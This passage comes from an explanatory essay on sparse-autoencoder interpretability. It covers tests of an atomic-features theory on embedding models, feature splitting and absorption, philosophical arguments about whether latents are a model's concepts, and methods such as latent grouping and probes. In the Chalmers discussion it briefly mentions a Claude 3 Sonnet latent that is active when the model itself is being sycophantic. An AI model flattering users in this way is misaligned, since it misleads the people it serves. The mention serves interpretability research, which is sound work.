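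The guarantee is weak. If the shares fall off as $i^{-1.6}$, the number of features it covers grows only as $m^{0.375}$, so a dictionary ten times larger is guaranteed to recover only about 2.4 times as many. Results in simulations were much better. With 4,096 known features in 512 dimensions and eight present per input, 94–96% of the latents in each smaller dictionary had a counterpart in every larger one that fired in nearly the same way.

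Peng and colleagues connect the principle to human languages, nearly all of which have words for things like rivers, knees and the color red. But people also share bodies and surroundings, so these words needn't come from a shared pressure towards short descriptions.

Nested features need a separate theorem because a child never occurs without its parent. The theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. In large enough dictionaries, it guarantees one latent that fires with the parent and one for each child. It does not guarantee the latents' directions, because moving part of the parent's direction between latents need not change when they fire.

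Absorption is a shift that changes which inputs a latent fires on, because it subtracts the child's strength from the activation of the parent's latent. The theorem excludes this by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, in which case the parent's latent would need a negative activation. In the synthetic data where Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption, both strengths were always 1, so the subtraction left exactly zero. The theorem's guarantee that general latents survive therefore depends on how the strengths of real features vary.

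### Matching latents across sizes

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in all larger ones. It also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common in both texts, and that large enough dictionaries should contain both parent and child features.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine, for example, can compare texts. They computed vectors for about 90 million questions, answers and encyclopedia passages and trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. The number of active latents, $k$, rose with size from 32 to 128. The loss had no L1 penalty.

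Two dictionaries were compared by linking every pair of latents, one from each, whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and then choosing the largest set of pairs in which no latent appeared twice. A latent is persistent if it has a partner in every larger dictionary. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary were persistent across all five larger sizes.

| Latents in source dictionary | Larger sizes compared | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched at the same size with another seed, Gemini |
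|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The number of persistent latents in the Gemini dictionaries grows from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as the theory predicts. But the share of latents that persist falls below half at 32,768 latents, even though latents in those dictionaries needed matches in only two larger ones. For Gemini, that share is close to the 54.5% of latents that have a match in another run of the same size. Many of the latents that don't persist at this size would therefore probably not have reappeared with a different seed either.

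A threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, but a latent could still meet it by matching a more specific latent. A latent for dogs in general could count as persistent because of a labrador latent that had absorbed the general direction, just as "blue square" narrowly matched "blue" at this threshold.

Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation between their activations, again with a threshold of 0.7. Under this rule, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted from 4,096. The rule excludes most matches of the dog–labrador kind, but a latent's counterpart can still miss many of its inputs. If a rare latent always fires at the same strength and its counterpart misses a share $q$ of the same inputs, their correlation is about $\sqrt{1-q}$, so the counterpart can miss half of them and still pass. Persistence is good evidence that a latent in a larger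 dictionary responds to much the same thing, but it doesn't show that the latent has no exceptions.

More common latents were more likely to persist. In the three largest dictionaries that could be tested, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% of the time for Gemini and 82–92% of the time for Nemotron. The recovery principle predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that an autoencoder learns a frequent pattern more reliably because it has more examples.

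### Different texts

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues split twelve of their datasets into two parts, once by whether they contained Wikipedia text and once at random. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on each of the four parts and compared these dictionaries with one another and with one trained on everything. Depending on the pair of dictionaries, 26–59% of latents had matches. Counting only matches where neither latent had a competing candidate lowered this only slightly, to 25–57%.

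The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched across training texts, and the median was 1%. Similar texts alone would therefore not produce such high agreement with every method.

Eight of the ten pairs of training sets share at least one dataset, so some of the agreement at the top of the range may come from shared texts. Even the lower figure is far above the baseline, though it leaves about three quarters of the latents unmatched.

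### Latents that vanish and return

The third prediction concerns parents and children, for which Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they picked the latent and threshold that identified it best on half of the data, then scored them on the other half. At every level of every hierarchy, the average F1 was highest for dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

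No dictionary reliably detected continents from city names alone, so the researchers put the names into questions such as "what continent is [city] in". The result shows that the embedding of such a question contains the answer in a form that one latent can detect, but not that the model categorizes every city by continent.

A general latent for words starting with "a" disappears and then comes back. The table gives, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words on which the best "starts with a" latent fires.

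| Latents | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of the words that the general latent misses, which is an example of absorption. In the largest dictionary, the general latent again fires on nearly all the words, alongside latents for the specific beginnings. Peng and colleagues call this pattern mesoscale splitting because the general latent misses these words only at intermediate dictionary sizes.

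They explain it by comparing latents with molecules. Suppose that the model's features, the atoms, include "pet", "cat" and "dog", and that every text about pets is about a cat or a dog. The contents of the dictionary then depend on how many latents it can spend on pets:

- With one latent, the best direction is $(2\,\mathbf{a}_{pet} + \mathbf{a}_{cat} + \mathbf{a}_{dog})/\sqrt{6}$. It fires on both kinds of text and reconstructs neither exactly.
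- With two, each combines "pet" with one animal. The reconstruction is exact, but no latent fires on both kinds.
- With three, the dictionary can have the atoms themselves, and a latent for pets in general is back.

The directions fit this account. The "ab" latent's direction in the 2,048-entry dictionary is roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. Likewise, one latent in the 4,096-entry dictionary fires on "transform" and also on texts about the Transformers film characters. A combination of 17 directions from the largest dictionary reproduces that latent's direction with a cosine similarity of 0.975. By my estimate, the best 17 of 131,072 random directions would explain about an eighth of its variance, while these 17 explain 95%.

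But the same arithmetic also works in the opposite direction. When Leask and colleagues decomposed a large dictionary with a much smaller one, "Einstein" looked like the molecule and "scientist" like the atom. Peng and colleagues say the 131,072-entry dictionary is only a stand-in for the atoms. Its latents count as atoms by construction.

The return of the "a" latent may also have little to do with dictionary size. The largest dictionary allows 128 active latents, while the one with 2,048 latents allows 32. When Peng and colleagues trained smaller dictionaries with $k = 128$, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from too tight a limit on active latents, which agrees with the finding that absorption is worse in sparser dictionaries.

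The molecular account also conflicts with the expectation of Bricken and colleagues that true features would form clusters of similar directions. If directions in a cluster are similar because each contains the same atom, they should become less similar in larger dictionaries with enough active latents. The median similarity among the latents for beginnings with "a" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, though $k$ also doubled.

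### A fixed budget and a charge for activity

Dorrell shows that a wide enough dictionary ends up with one latent per ray of the data, and that no optimal dictionary has a general latent alongside a specific one that fires only when the general one does. Peng and colleagues show that larger dictionaries contain both kinds of latent. The two results are compatible because they concern different losses.

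Suppose a text has the feature "pet" at strength 3 and "cat" at strength 4, in perpendicular directions. Two separate latents have a total activation of 7, while a single latent along the combined direction has an activation of 5. An L1 penalty is proportional to total activation, so it favors the single latent. A TopK loss that allows two active latents is zero for both solutions, because both reconstruct the vector perfectly.

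Now suppose the next text has strengths 4 and 3, and the one after that 5 and 1. The combined latent no longer fits, and each new ratio needs its own latent. Each added latent lowers the L1 penalty, so splitting continues. Under TopK, the two separate latents already reconstruct all such texts, so a further latent is more useful for a feature the dictionary still lacks.

Three conditions limit this reconciliation. If only one latent can be active, TopK also needs a combined latent to reconstruct the text, so the value of $k$ matters a great deal. The theory's inequality on $A$ also excludes dictionaries with nearly parallel latents, but the dictionary in Dorrell's limit can contain many of them, and TopK training has no term that enforces the exclusion. Finally, the uniqueness theorem does not cover dictionaries with more than $M$ latents, $K$ of which can be active. Under TopK, such a dictionary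 could use its extra latents for combinations without penalty.

Endless splitting under an L1 penalty is therefore no evidence against a definite list of features, because it would happen even if the list existed. The return of general latents under TopK also can't show that TopK is the right loss for a given model. TopK is the right loss if the postulate is true, and evidence for the postulate has to come from the matches.

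### Embedding models and latents without a match

An embedding is a model's final output, trained to make related texts similar, and no later layer computes anything from it. Most of the splitting and absorption results concern the middle layers of language models, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next test. In one middle layer of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that a latent reappeared on average in about 75% of other runs at the same similarity threshold, but they kept the dictionary size fixed.

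*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar theory for language models themselves. It proves that, under certain conditions, autoencoders whose latents fire above a threshold can reliably identify the atoms. Applying either theory therefore requires a way to check whether a real model satisfies its conditions.

In the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents matched across the two embedding models when the threshold for the correlation of their activations was 0.7, and 27,000 matched when it was 0.5. Shared latents include one for trade tariffs and one for mechanical bearings. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a conference abstract on the same theory, treats such overlap as a fourth prediction. At the stricter threshold, though, more than 90% of the latents have no match.

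Another difficulty is that the recovery principle assumes the researcher knows the sparsity $K$ and that it is the same for dictionaries of every size, while the main experiments used a $k$ that rose with size. Raising $k$ is reasonable, because a smaller dictionary contains fewer of the features present in a given text. But when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents, persistence at 4,096 fell to 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron. Persistence was still substantial, but the headline figure of about 70% depends partly on the choice of $k$.

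The theory is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify $K$ or the dictionary size at which the parents should return. On *SAEBench*, absorption increased with width in every design, up to about 65,000 latents. A defender can answer that those dictionaries allowed too few active latents, or that they were still in the middle range where parents are missing, and either may be true.

The latents without a match are the largest gap in this evidence. They make up about 30% of the dictionaries with 4,096 latents and 50–60% of those with 32,768. In the simulations, where the features were known to exist and the sparsity was right, only about 5% of latents failed to persist, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. Peng and colleagues can explain the unmatched latents as molecules that larger dictionaries break up, or as rare features that a particular run happened to find. But they may instead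 be like the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found, which differ between runs but share a region of activation space. In that case a larger dictionary would not replace them with atoms, because the region has no preferred set of directions. The experiments on the two embedding models do not distinguish between these possibilities.

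## Whether method-dependence shows that a dictionary entry is not a concept

A dictionary's latents change with its size, sparsity, seed, design and training text, while the language model under study stays the same. It is tempting to conclude that the latents can't be the model's concepts. Written out, the argument is:

1. Which concepts a model has does not depend on the choices of the person studying it.
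2. Which latents a dictionary contains, and what they respond to, does depend on those choices.
3. So no latent is, as such, one of the model's concepts.

### The strong feature hypothesis

This argument is most naturally directed against the strong feature hypothesis, which Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, described and criticized in his 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The hypothesis says that a model computes only with directions (the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis) and that each direction stands for one thing a person can understand in isolation. If both claims are true, a long enough list of labeled directions describes the model completely.

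Smith doubted that many researchers would defend the hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but he thought some of their plans depended on it, such as checking a model's safety by listing all its features and inspecting each one. He worked on sparse autoencoders and thought they could be useful even if the hypothesis was false. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title, and that the view had become much less common.

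Smith came to regard a different objection as fatal, one that does not rely on method-dependence. If a model understands dogs by activating a dog feature, we still need to explain what makes that feature about dogs. Appealing to a further representation inside the model raises the same question again. Smith's answer is that a representation gets its meaning from how the rest of the network uses it. On this view, even a latent that appeared in every dictionary would not be a concept just because it fires on dogs.

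The philosopher David Chalmers gives another reason to doubt that every dictionary entry is a concept in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent labeled "sycophancy" is active when the model itself is being sycophantic. People can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so this latent may mark a state of the model rather than a concept it applies. Chalmers therefore prefers the neutral word "feature" for interpretable latents, though he thinks many, such as one for Rwanda, may well correspond to concepts.

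So a latent can fail to be a concept no matter how stable it is. The remaining question is whether instability is a further reason to deny that latents are concepts.

### Concepts at different scales

The question of which concepts a language model has may have no single answer until a method for finding them is specified, even though the model's weights are fixed before anyone trains an autoencoder on it. The length of Norway's coast similarly depends on the ruler used to measure it. A shorter ruler follows more of the inlets and gives a greater length. No single length is right, but the coast determines the length for each ruler.

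Smith raises this problem for concepts. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether "dog" and "greyhound" can both be simple. He doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts.

Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a way to treat such concepts as real without choosing one level of detail. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it can be used to describe the data in fewer bits than listing the data item by item. Two observers may find different patterns in the same data, one a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a more complicated pattern with few. Both descriptions save bits, and Dennett thinks the choice between them depends on the observers' purposes.

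The base64 latents fit this account. One broad latent describes base64 text simply but with some error, and three narrower latents describe it with less error. If both patterns are real, concepts are independent of the researcher only once someone has specified the scale. The argument from method-dependence is then much weaker, because dictionary size is roughly a choice of scale, and different scales should give different latents.

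In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think that researchers find feature splitting troubling because they assume that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these levels as the only real one. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event when explaining a reflex and as a complicated one when explaining ion channels. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, a position philosophers call explanatory pluralism.

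Scale doesn't explain all of the variation, though. Changing the random seed doesn't change the scale, and two descriptions can differ at the same scale. In the toy case of colored shapes, six latents (three colors and three shapes) and nine latents (one for each combination) both describe every input without error. Comparing them by Dennett's test requires choosing a code. If the code uses the fact that every input has one color and one shape, both dictionaries need $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits per input, and the six-latent description is shorter overall because it stores three fewer directions. If the code must allow any two of the six latents, the six-latent dictionary needs $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits per input, and the nine-latent description becomes shorter after enough inputs.

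Someone who thinks a model has definite concepts can reply that this counts only the bits needed to describe activations. If the later layers respond to "blue" in the same way whatever the shape, a description of the whole model is simpler with a separate entry for blue. So the whole model may provide a reason to choose one list of entries even where its activations at one layer don't.

### Missing latents and changed latents

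The claim that latents depend on the researcher's choices is partly trivial. A dictionary can have a single latent, so no latent appears in every possible dictionary. A small telescope misses most stars, but that doesn't make the stars it detects artifacts. Any direction in activation space exists whether or not a dictionary includes it. A dictionary may omit a direction only because using its limited entries for other directions gave a lower training loss.

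The argument's conclusion also covers every latent, but only some latents have been shown to be unstable. About half of the latents in one set of GPT-2 dictionaries recurred in nearly every run. In dictionaries for two embedding models, about 70% of the latents at one size had a counterpart at every larger size. Smith wrote in a 2024 comment under his essay that strong versions of the hypothesis predict a set of "ground truth" features that a wide enough or well-tuned autoencoder should converge on. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* now provides some evidence, although it concerns embedding models and leaves many latents without a match.

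But at the thresholds used for matching, a latent's counterpart can miss many of the inputs on which the original fires. The part of the premise about what latents respond to is therefore more serious than the part about which ones appear, because errors in what they respond to can make a dictionary misleading rather than just incomplete.

Even within one dictionary, a latent can seem to respond to different things depending on which inputs are examined. When Smith traced how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. When he looked at the passages from the whole dataset that activated them most strongly, many of the same latents seemed to have a more specific role. Smith takes this to show that a latent's meaning in one computation need not be its meaning everywhere, so a label based on strong activations can miss what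 the latent does in a particular task.

### Varying instruments and fixed objects

Even if every latent varied with the method, it wouldn't follow without further argument that dictionary entries are not concepts. Thermometers differ in scale, speed and accuracy, but they can all measure the temperature of the same room. Their readings depend partly on the instrument, which is a reason to calibrate them but not to doubt that the room has a temperature.

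Williams and colleagues use a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space. The content is what that item represents, such as dogs. "Dog" and "chien" are different vehicles with much the same content. Researchers use "feature" for both vehicle and content, which makes it easy to mistake a change of vehicle for a change of content. If two dictionaries have dog latents with somewhat different directions, it doesn't follow that either has the wrong content.

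Read literally, the argument's conclusion is trivially true. A latent belongs to the autoencoder and the model computes without it, so no latent is identical to one of the model's concepts. The substantive question is whether a latent picks out something the model represents, and variation across methods alone doesn't rule that out.

The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed a standard for such cases in "Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination" (1981). He called something robust if we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways, and treated robustness as a mark of what is real. Philosophers often illustrate this with the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin collected about a dozen estimates of this number, based on phenomena as different as Brownian motion and the blue of the sky. Their agreement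 would have been a remarkable coincidence if there were no molecules.

The standard requires independent methods, and two runs of the same autoencoder with different seeds are not very independent. Both use the same loss and the same text, so any bias in the loss, such as the L1 penalty's tendency to produce absorption, will appear in both. Wimsatt warned that methods sharing a false assumption can all produce the same mistake.

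Evidence is stronger when it comes from methods with little in common. The direction for starting with "S" is robust in this sense, because a labeled probe, the model's own spelling and the ablation of a latent all give evidence for it. The set of tokens on which latent 6510 fires lacks this support, because only the autoencoder treats "short" as an exception. Wimsatt's standard therefore applies to particular claims about a latent, and the same latent can pass on one claim and fail on another.

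A feature can be real even if some methods fail to find it, however. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Likewise, a feature that appears with only one kind of autoencoder might be an artifact of that autoencoder, or it might be something real that the other kinds fail to detect.

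### Differences of grain and gaps in extension

Splitting and absorption both make the latents depend on the method, but they create different problems.

Splitting changes how finely a dictionary describes the model. When latents for base64 letters and base64 digits replace a broad base64 latent, the two dictionaries are compatible, because the model can distinguish base64 from other text and also distinguish letters from digits within it. They conflict only if the lack of a broad latent counts as evidence that the model has no broad category. The strong feature hypothesis encourages that inference because it assumes that its list of directions is complete.

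Smith compares the search for ever more features to a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name and can't understand why this is the opposite of a number system. A dictionary that splits far enough would have the same defect, with an entry for every case and none for what the cases share. But the defect would be in the dictionary, and the model might still generalize well.

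Some splits are also better grounded than others. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model learns a distinction if drawing it helps predict the next token. It will separate the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if different words tend to follow each. By this test, the split between "the" in algebra and "the" in machine learning is the model's own, since the two latents favor different continuations. The arcs into which an autoencoder divides a circle of values are harder to justify by this test, because nothing about the circle favors one set of borders over another. Here method-dependence is a good reason to regard the borders as artifacts, though the circle itself may be real.

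Absorption leaves gaps in a latent's extension, the set of things it applies to. These gaps matter at every scale, because "words starting with S, except 'short' and a few others" is never a natural category. This description also does badly on Dennett's test, because it has to name each exception, and naming one token from Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 takes 18 bits.

Absorption also impairs the function that Beckmann and Queloz consider central to concepts, which is to bring very different appearances of the same thing under one representation. On their account, a model's features resemble human concepts because these features perform that function. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. A general latent that does not activate on some of its instances performs this function only in part.

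Latent 6510's failure to activate on "short" is a gap in the autoencoder's account of the model, unlike the mistakes people make when they misapply a concept. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a genuine concept must allow for correct and incorrect applications. On one theory they discuss, training gives some of a model's internal states the function of representing something, and a state that is active for the wrong thing is then in error. But the model spells "short" correctly, so it makes no error when the latent is inactive. The autoencoder was trained for accurate and sparse reconstruction, and leaving the latent inactive on "short" helps with that. The latent therefore can't have the same extension as whatever the model uses to spell.

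This reasoning works only because we have a list of words that start with "S" and other evidence about how the model treats them. A model's concept could itself have gaps, just as a child might not count penguins as birds, and a latent with the same gaps would be accurate. For a property such as deception, which has no agreed list of instances, it would be hard to tell whether the gaps were in the latent or in the model's concept.

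### What causal effects can establish

A common defense of latents is that they affect the model's behavior. One of Beckmann and Queloz's criteria is that the model must use a latent's direction in producing its behavior, because a latent that merely correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge might not represent it. When researchers at Anthropic set the bridge latent to ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the latent is more than a correlate.

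This is good evidence that the direction matters to the model, but it doesn't show that the direction is a single unit. Let $F$ be the function that the later layers compute from an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. Ablating latent $i$ changes the output from

$$F(\mathbf{x}) \quad\text{to}\quad F(\mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i).$$

The later layers receive only the vector. If several latents in a second dictionary have contributions that add up to $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, switching them all off has exactly the same effect as switching off latent $i$ in the first. Removing "blue square" from the nine-latent dictionary affects the model in the same way as removing "blue" and "square" from the six-latent one. The bridge experiment would also have come out the same if the direction were a sum of "bridge", "San Francisco", "landmark" and something unique to this bridge. The experiment tests the effect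 of changing the vector, and many dictionaries can describe the same change.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this can get, using trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or by checking whether the first is true but not the second, or the second but not the first.

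Méloux and colleagues tested candidate algorithms by setting an intermediate step of the algorithm to the value it would have on another input, making the corresponding change inside the network, and comparing the outputs. They tested only two algorithms, but both matched the network perfectly, each at several places in the network. They also found several sub-networks that reproduced the behavior without error, and several consistent interpretations of each.

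Méloux and colleagues' result is harder for pluralists to accommodate than feature splitting is. Biologists' descriptions of cells and organs coexist because they answer different questions at different levels. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behavior to be explained and the way of simplifying it, so the remaining explanations are competing answers to the same question. They don't claim that this makes such explanations useless, since someone could want an explanation only to predict the network's behavior or help control it.

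The small size of the networks limits what they can show about language models. XOR has only four possible combinations of inputs, so there are very few cases in which two rival explanations could differ. A language model has an enormous number of inputs, and explanations that agree on the first thousand may differ on the next. But it also has many more places in which a candidate algorithm could appear to fit.

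*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) proves a related result, with a recipe for constructing mappings and interventions under which a network counts as implementing any suitable algorithm. People often feel that the network doesn't really implement some of these algorithms, and the paper attributes this feeling to intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

One such intuition concerns new cases. The paper imagines a child who has learned a task about sameness. Someone who thinks the child has learned a general rule will expect the child to succeed with unfamiliar shapes. If the child fails, the earlier test didn't probe the ability that the rule describes. Labels for latents can be tested the same way. If "starts with S" is the right label for latent 6510, the latent should fire on S-words nobody has checked, but it doesn't fire on "short". A linear probe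 with the same label does detect that word. Testing on new cases can therefore distinguish some descriptions that interventions on old cases cannot.

Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, cover associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Training a sparse autoencoder gives evidence only on the lowest rung, by showing that a certain sparse set of directions reconstructs the data. A label that predicts when a latent fires is on the same rung. An ablation gives evidence about interventions, but only for that ablation and the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often draw conclusions that belong on a higher rung than their evidence, for example by claiming that the latents correspond to a unique set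 of concepts after showing only a good reconstruction.

### Three possible conclusions

People often confuse three conclusions they could draw from the claim that latents depend on the method: that a particular latent is not the model's concept, that nobody can tell which concepts the model has, and that there is no fact about which concepts it has.

The claim about a particular latent needs evidence about that latent. The evidence about latent 6510 is strong, but it doesn't count against the Arabic latent, whose gaps seem minor. That evidence also relies on knowing something about how the model represents first letters, so anyone who accepts the claim on these grounds can't consistently hold that nothing can be known about the model's concepts.

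The claim that nobody can tell whether a dictionary entry is a concept is about the limits of evidence. Joshi and colleagues describe such limits using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that no available observation or intervention can distinguish. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can show whether a model represents them separately. The paper compares this with first contact between speakers of unrelated languages, where a word spoken on a cold day might refer to the temperature, discomfort or something else. Researchers can shrink the class by varying sentiment while holding the topic fixed.

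An equivalence class also supports positive conclusions about whatever all its members share. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries use different units to describe the same set of vectors. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the unstable latents differ individually from seed to seed but occupy much the same part of activation space. Researchers can therefore make claims about that shared region while leaving open how it divides into units.

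The claim that there is no fact of the matter is the strongest, and method-dependence alone can't establish it. It also requires the premise that no evidence, even evidence not yet collected, could favor one list over another. Dennett accepted a similar conclusion about people in "Real Patterns", where he allowed that two observers might attribute different beliefs to someone and both predict the person's behavior well, with no deeper fact making one of them right. Such a conclusion is plausible for the borders between arcs on a circle, but much less plausible for first letters, where removing one direction changes what the model spells.

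Even if no dictionary contained a suitable latent for a concept, there could still be a fact about whether the model has that concept. Following another essay by Dennett, Smith distinguishes explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess program might look up a stored rule for how knights move, or it might have many separate mechanisms that together make it move knights correctly. In the second case the program knows the rule, but no part of it represents the rule. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, without representing the reason anywhere. A language model could have some of its concepts in this way, applying them reliably although none of its directions represents them.

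### Realism, pluralism and instrumentalism

These conclusions correspond loosely to general attitudes towards features. The clearest realists are Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behavior that researchers have to extract, and they argue that this explanation is unique. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit because nobody could see them. They don't claim that features are the directions sparse autoencoders find.

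For a realist, splitting and absorption are measurement problems. Beckmann and Queloz write in this spirit in a footnote, where they say that absorption or splitting can leave latents "misaligned with actual features" and that researchers are already proposing solutions. In describing the problem this way, they presuppose that there are actual features.

A realist still needs a way to tell which dictionary has found the model's concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer match the model's. At any one layer, this criterion can't distinguish between the dictionaries for colored shapes, since both reproduce every activation exactly. They think a good explanation also compresses the data in a way that helps people understand it. That might favor the six-latent dictionary, but a choice based on human understanding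 is closer to pluralism than to realism.

Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues can accept both a dictionary with a broad base64 latent and one with three narrow ones, and choose between them according to the task. But pluralism doesn't imply that all dictionaries are equally good. Pluralists judge decompositions by how well they support prediction and intervention, and absorption makes a latent worse for both because the latent misses some of its instances.

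Instrumentalists care about whether a dictionary is useful and leave open whether its entries correspond to anything in the model. Smith has moved toward this view and now regards sparse autoencoders as tools for exploration and debugging, not as a search for the model's "ground truth" variables. The first claims for them were also fairly modest. Bricken and colleagues offered latents as "a more monosemantic unit of analysis" than neurons, which compares the two as tools. A latent with gaps can be adequate for exploration, since a researcher who notices an interesting pattern can test it in other ways, but someone who relies on the same latent to flag problems needs to know what it misses.

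Joshi and colleagues raise this difficulty about any purely practical standard. They describe probes that accurately predict a property even though pushing the model along the same direction doesn't reliably change its behavior, and interventions that work on test prompts but fail on others. A tool's past usefulness is a reason to expect it to stay useful only if the conditions that made it work still hold. For a latent, those conditions include which words happened to get their own entries during dictionary training.

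## What else could count as a concept inside a model

A model may have a general concept even if every dictionary entry for it has gaps. Researchers have looked for such concepts in groups of latents, in directions found with labeled examples, in subspaces of several dimensions and in the model's weights. Others choose whichever dictionary works best for a task, without looking for the model's own units. Each approach avoids some of the choices that shape a dictionary's latents but requires other choices.

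### Groups of latents

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic group latents by hand when they trace how a model produces an answer. They train a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts what the model's neurons add to the activation vector. Its entries are also latents, though they call them features. For each prompt, they draw a graph of the active latents, with arrows showing how much each one adds to the activation of later ones.

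In one example, a small 18-layer model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers merge them into a single node, called a supernode, because only the initial "D" matters for this prompt and all three increase the activation of the same later latents.

The researchers group latents that fire in similar contexts, have similar connections, or have similar effects on the output, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They tried clustering the latents automatically, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

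Researchers need to group latents because of feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No latent was active on all twelve, and latents were less general in larger transcoders.

Interventions on groups of latents can work well. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Using a transcoder with 30 million latents, they found one group for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group and activated a California group taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the groups before intervening, so they could not adjust them to fit the result. But they say their method gives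 satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state, but weaker evidence for exactly which latents belong in the Texas group, because other groups of latents can add up to the same vector.

Other researchers have tried to replace human judgment in forming these groups. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a pipeline in which a language model groups latents based on their descriptions. The pipeline recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. This saves work, but the groups now depend on the descriptions and on the language model's criteria for grouping latents.

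The rule for grouping latents also makes a large difference. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares groups of latents that behave alike with groups whose directions are similar. Latents in the behavior-based groups had much more similar activation patterns (0.762, against 0.130 for the direction-based groups). This measure favors the behavior-based groups because it compares behavior, but the gap also shows that the two rules produce very different groups.

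A third rule is to group latents that fire together. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* found groups that stood either for countries or for relations between a country and an attribute, such as its capital. Ablating either kind changed the model's answers predictably. This rule would fail on absorption, because the latent for "short" replaces the one for "starts with S" on the word "short", so the two don't fire together.

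### A direction from labeled examples

A linear probe doesn't need a dictionary. Researchers collect activation vectors for tokens that do and don't start with "S" and look for weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the first kind and close to 0 for the second. This probe correctly classified "short", on which latent 6510 was silent.

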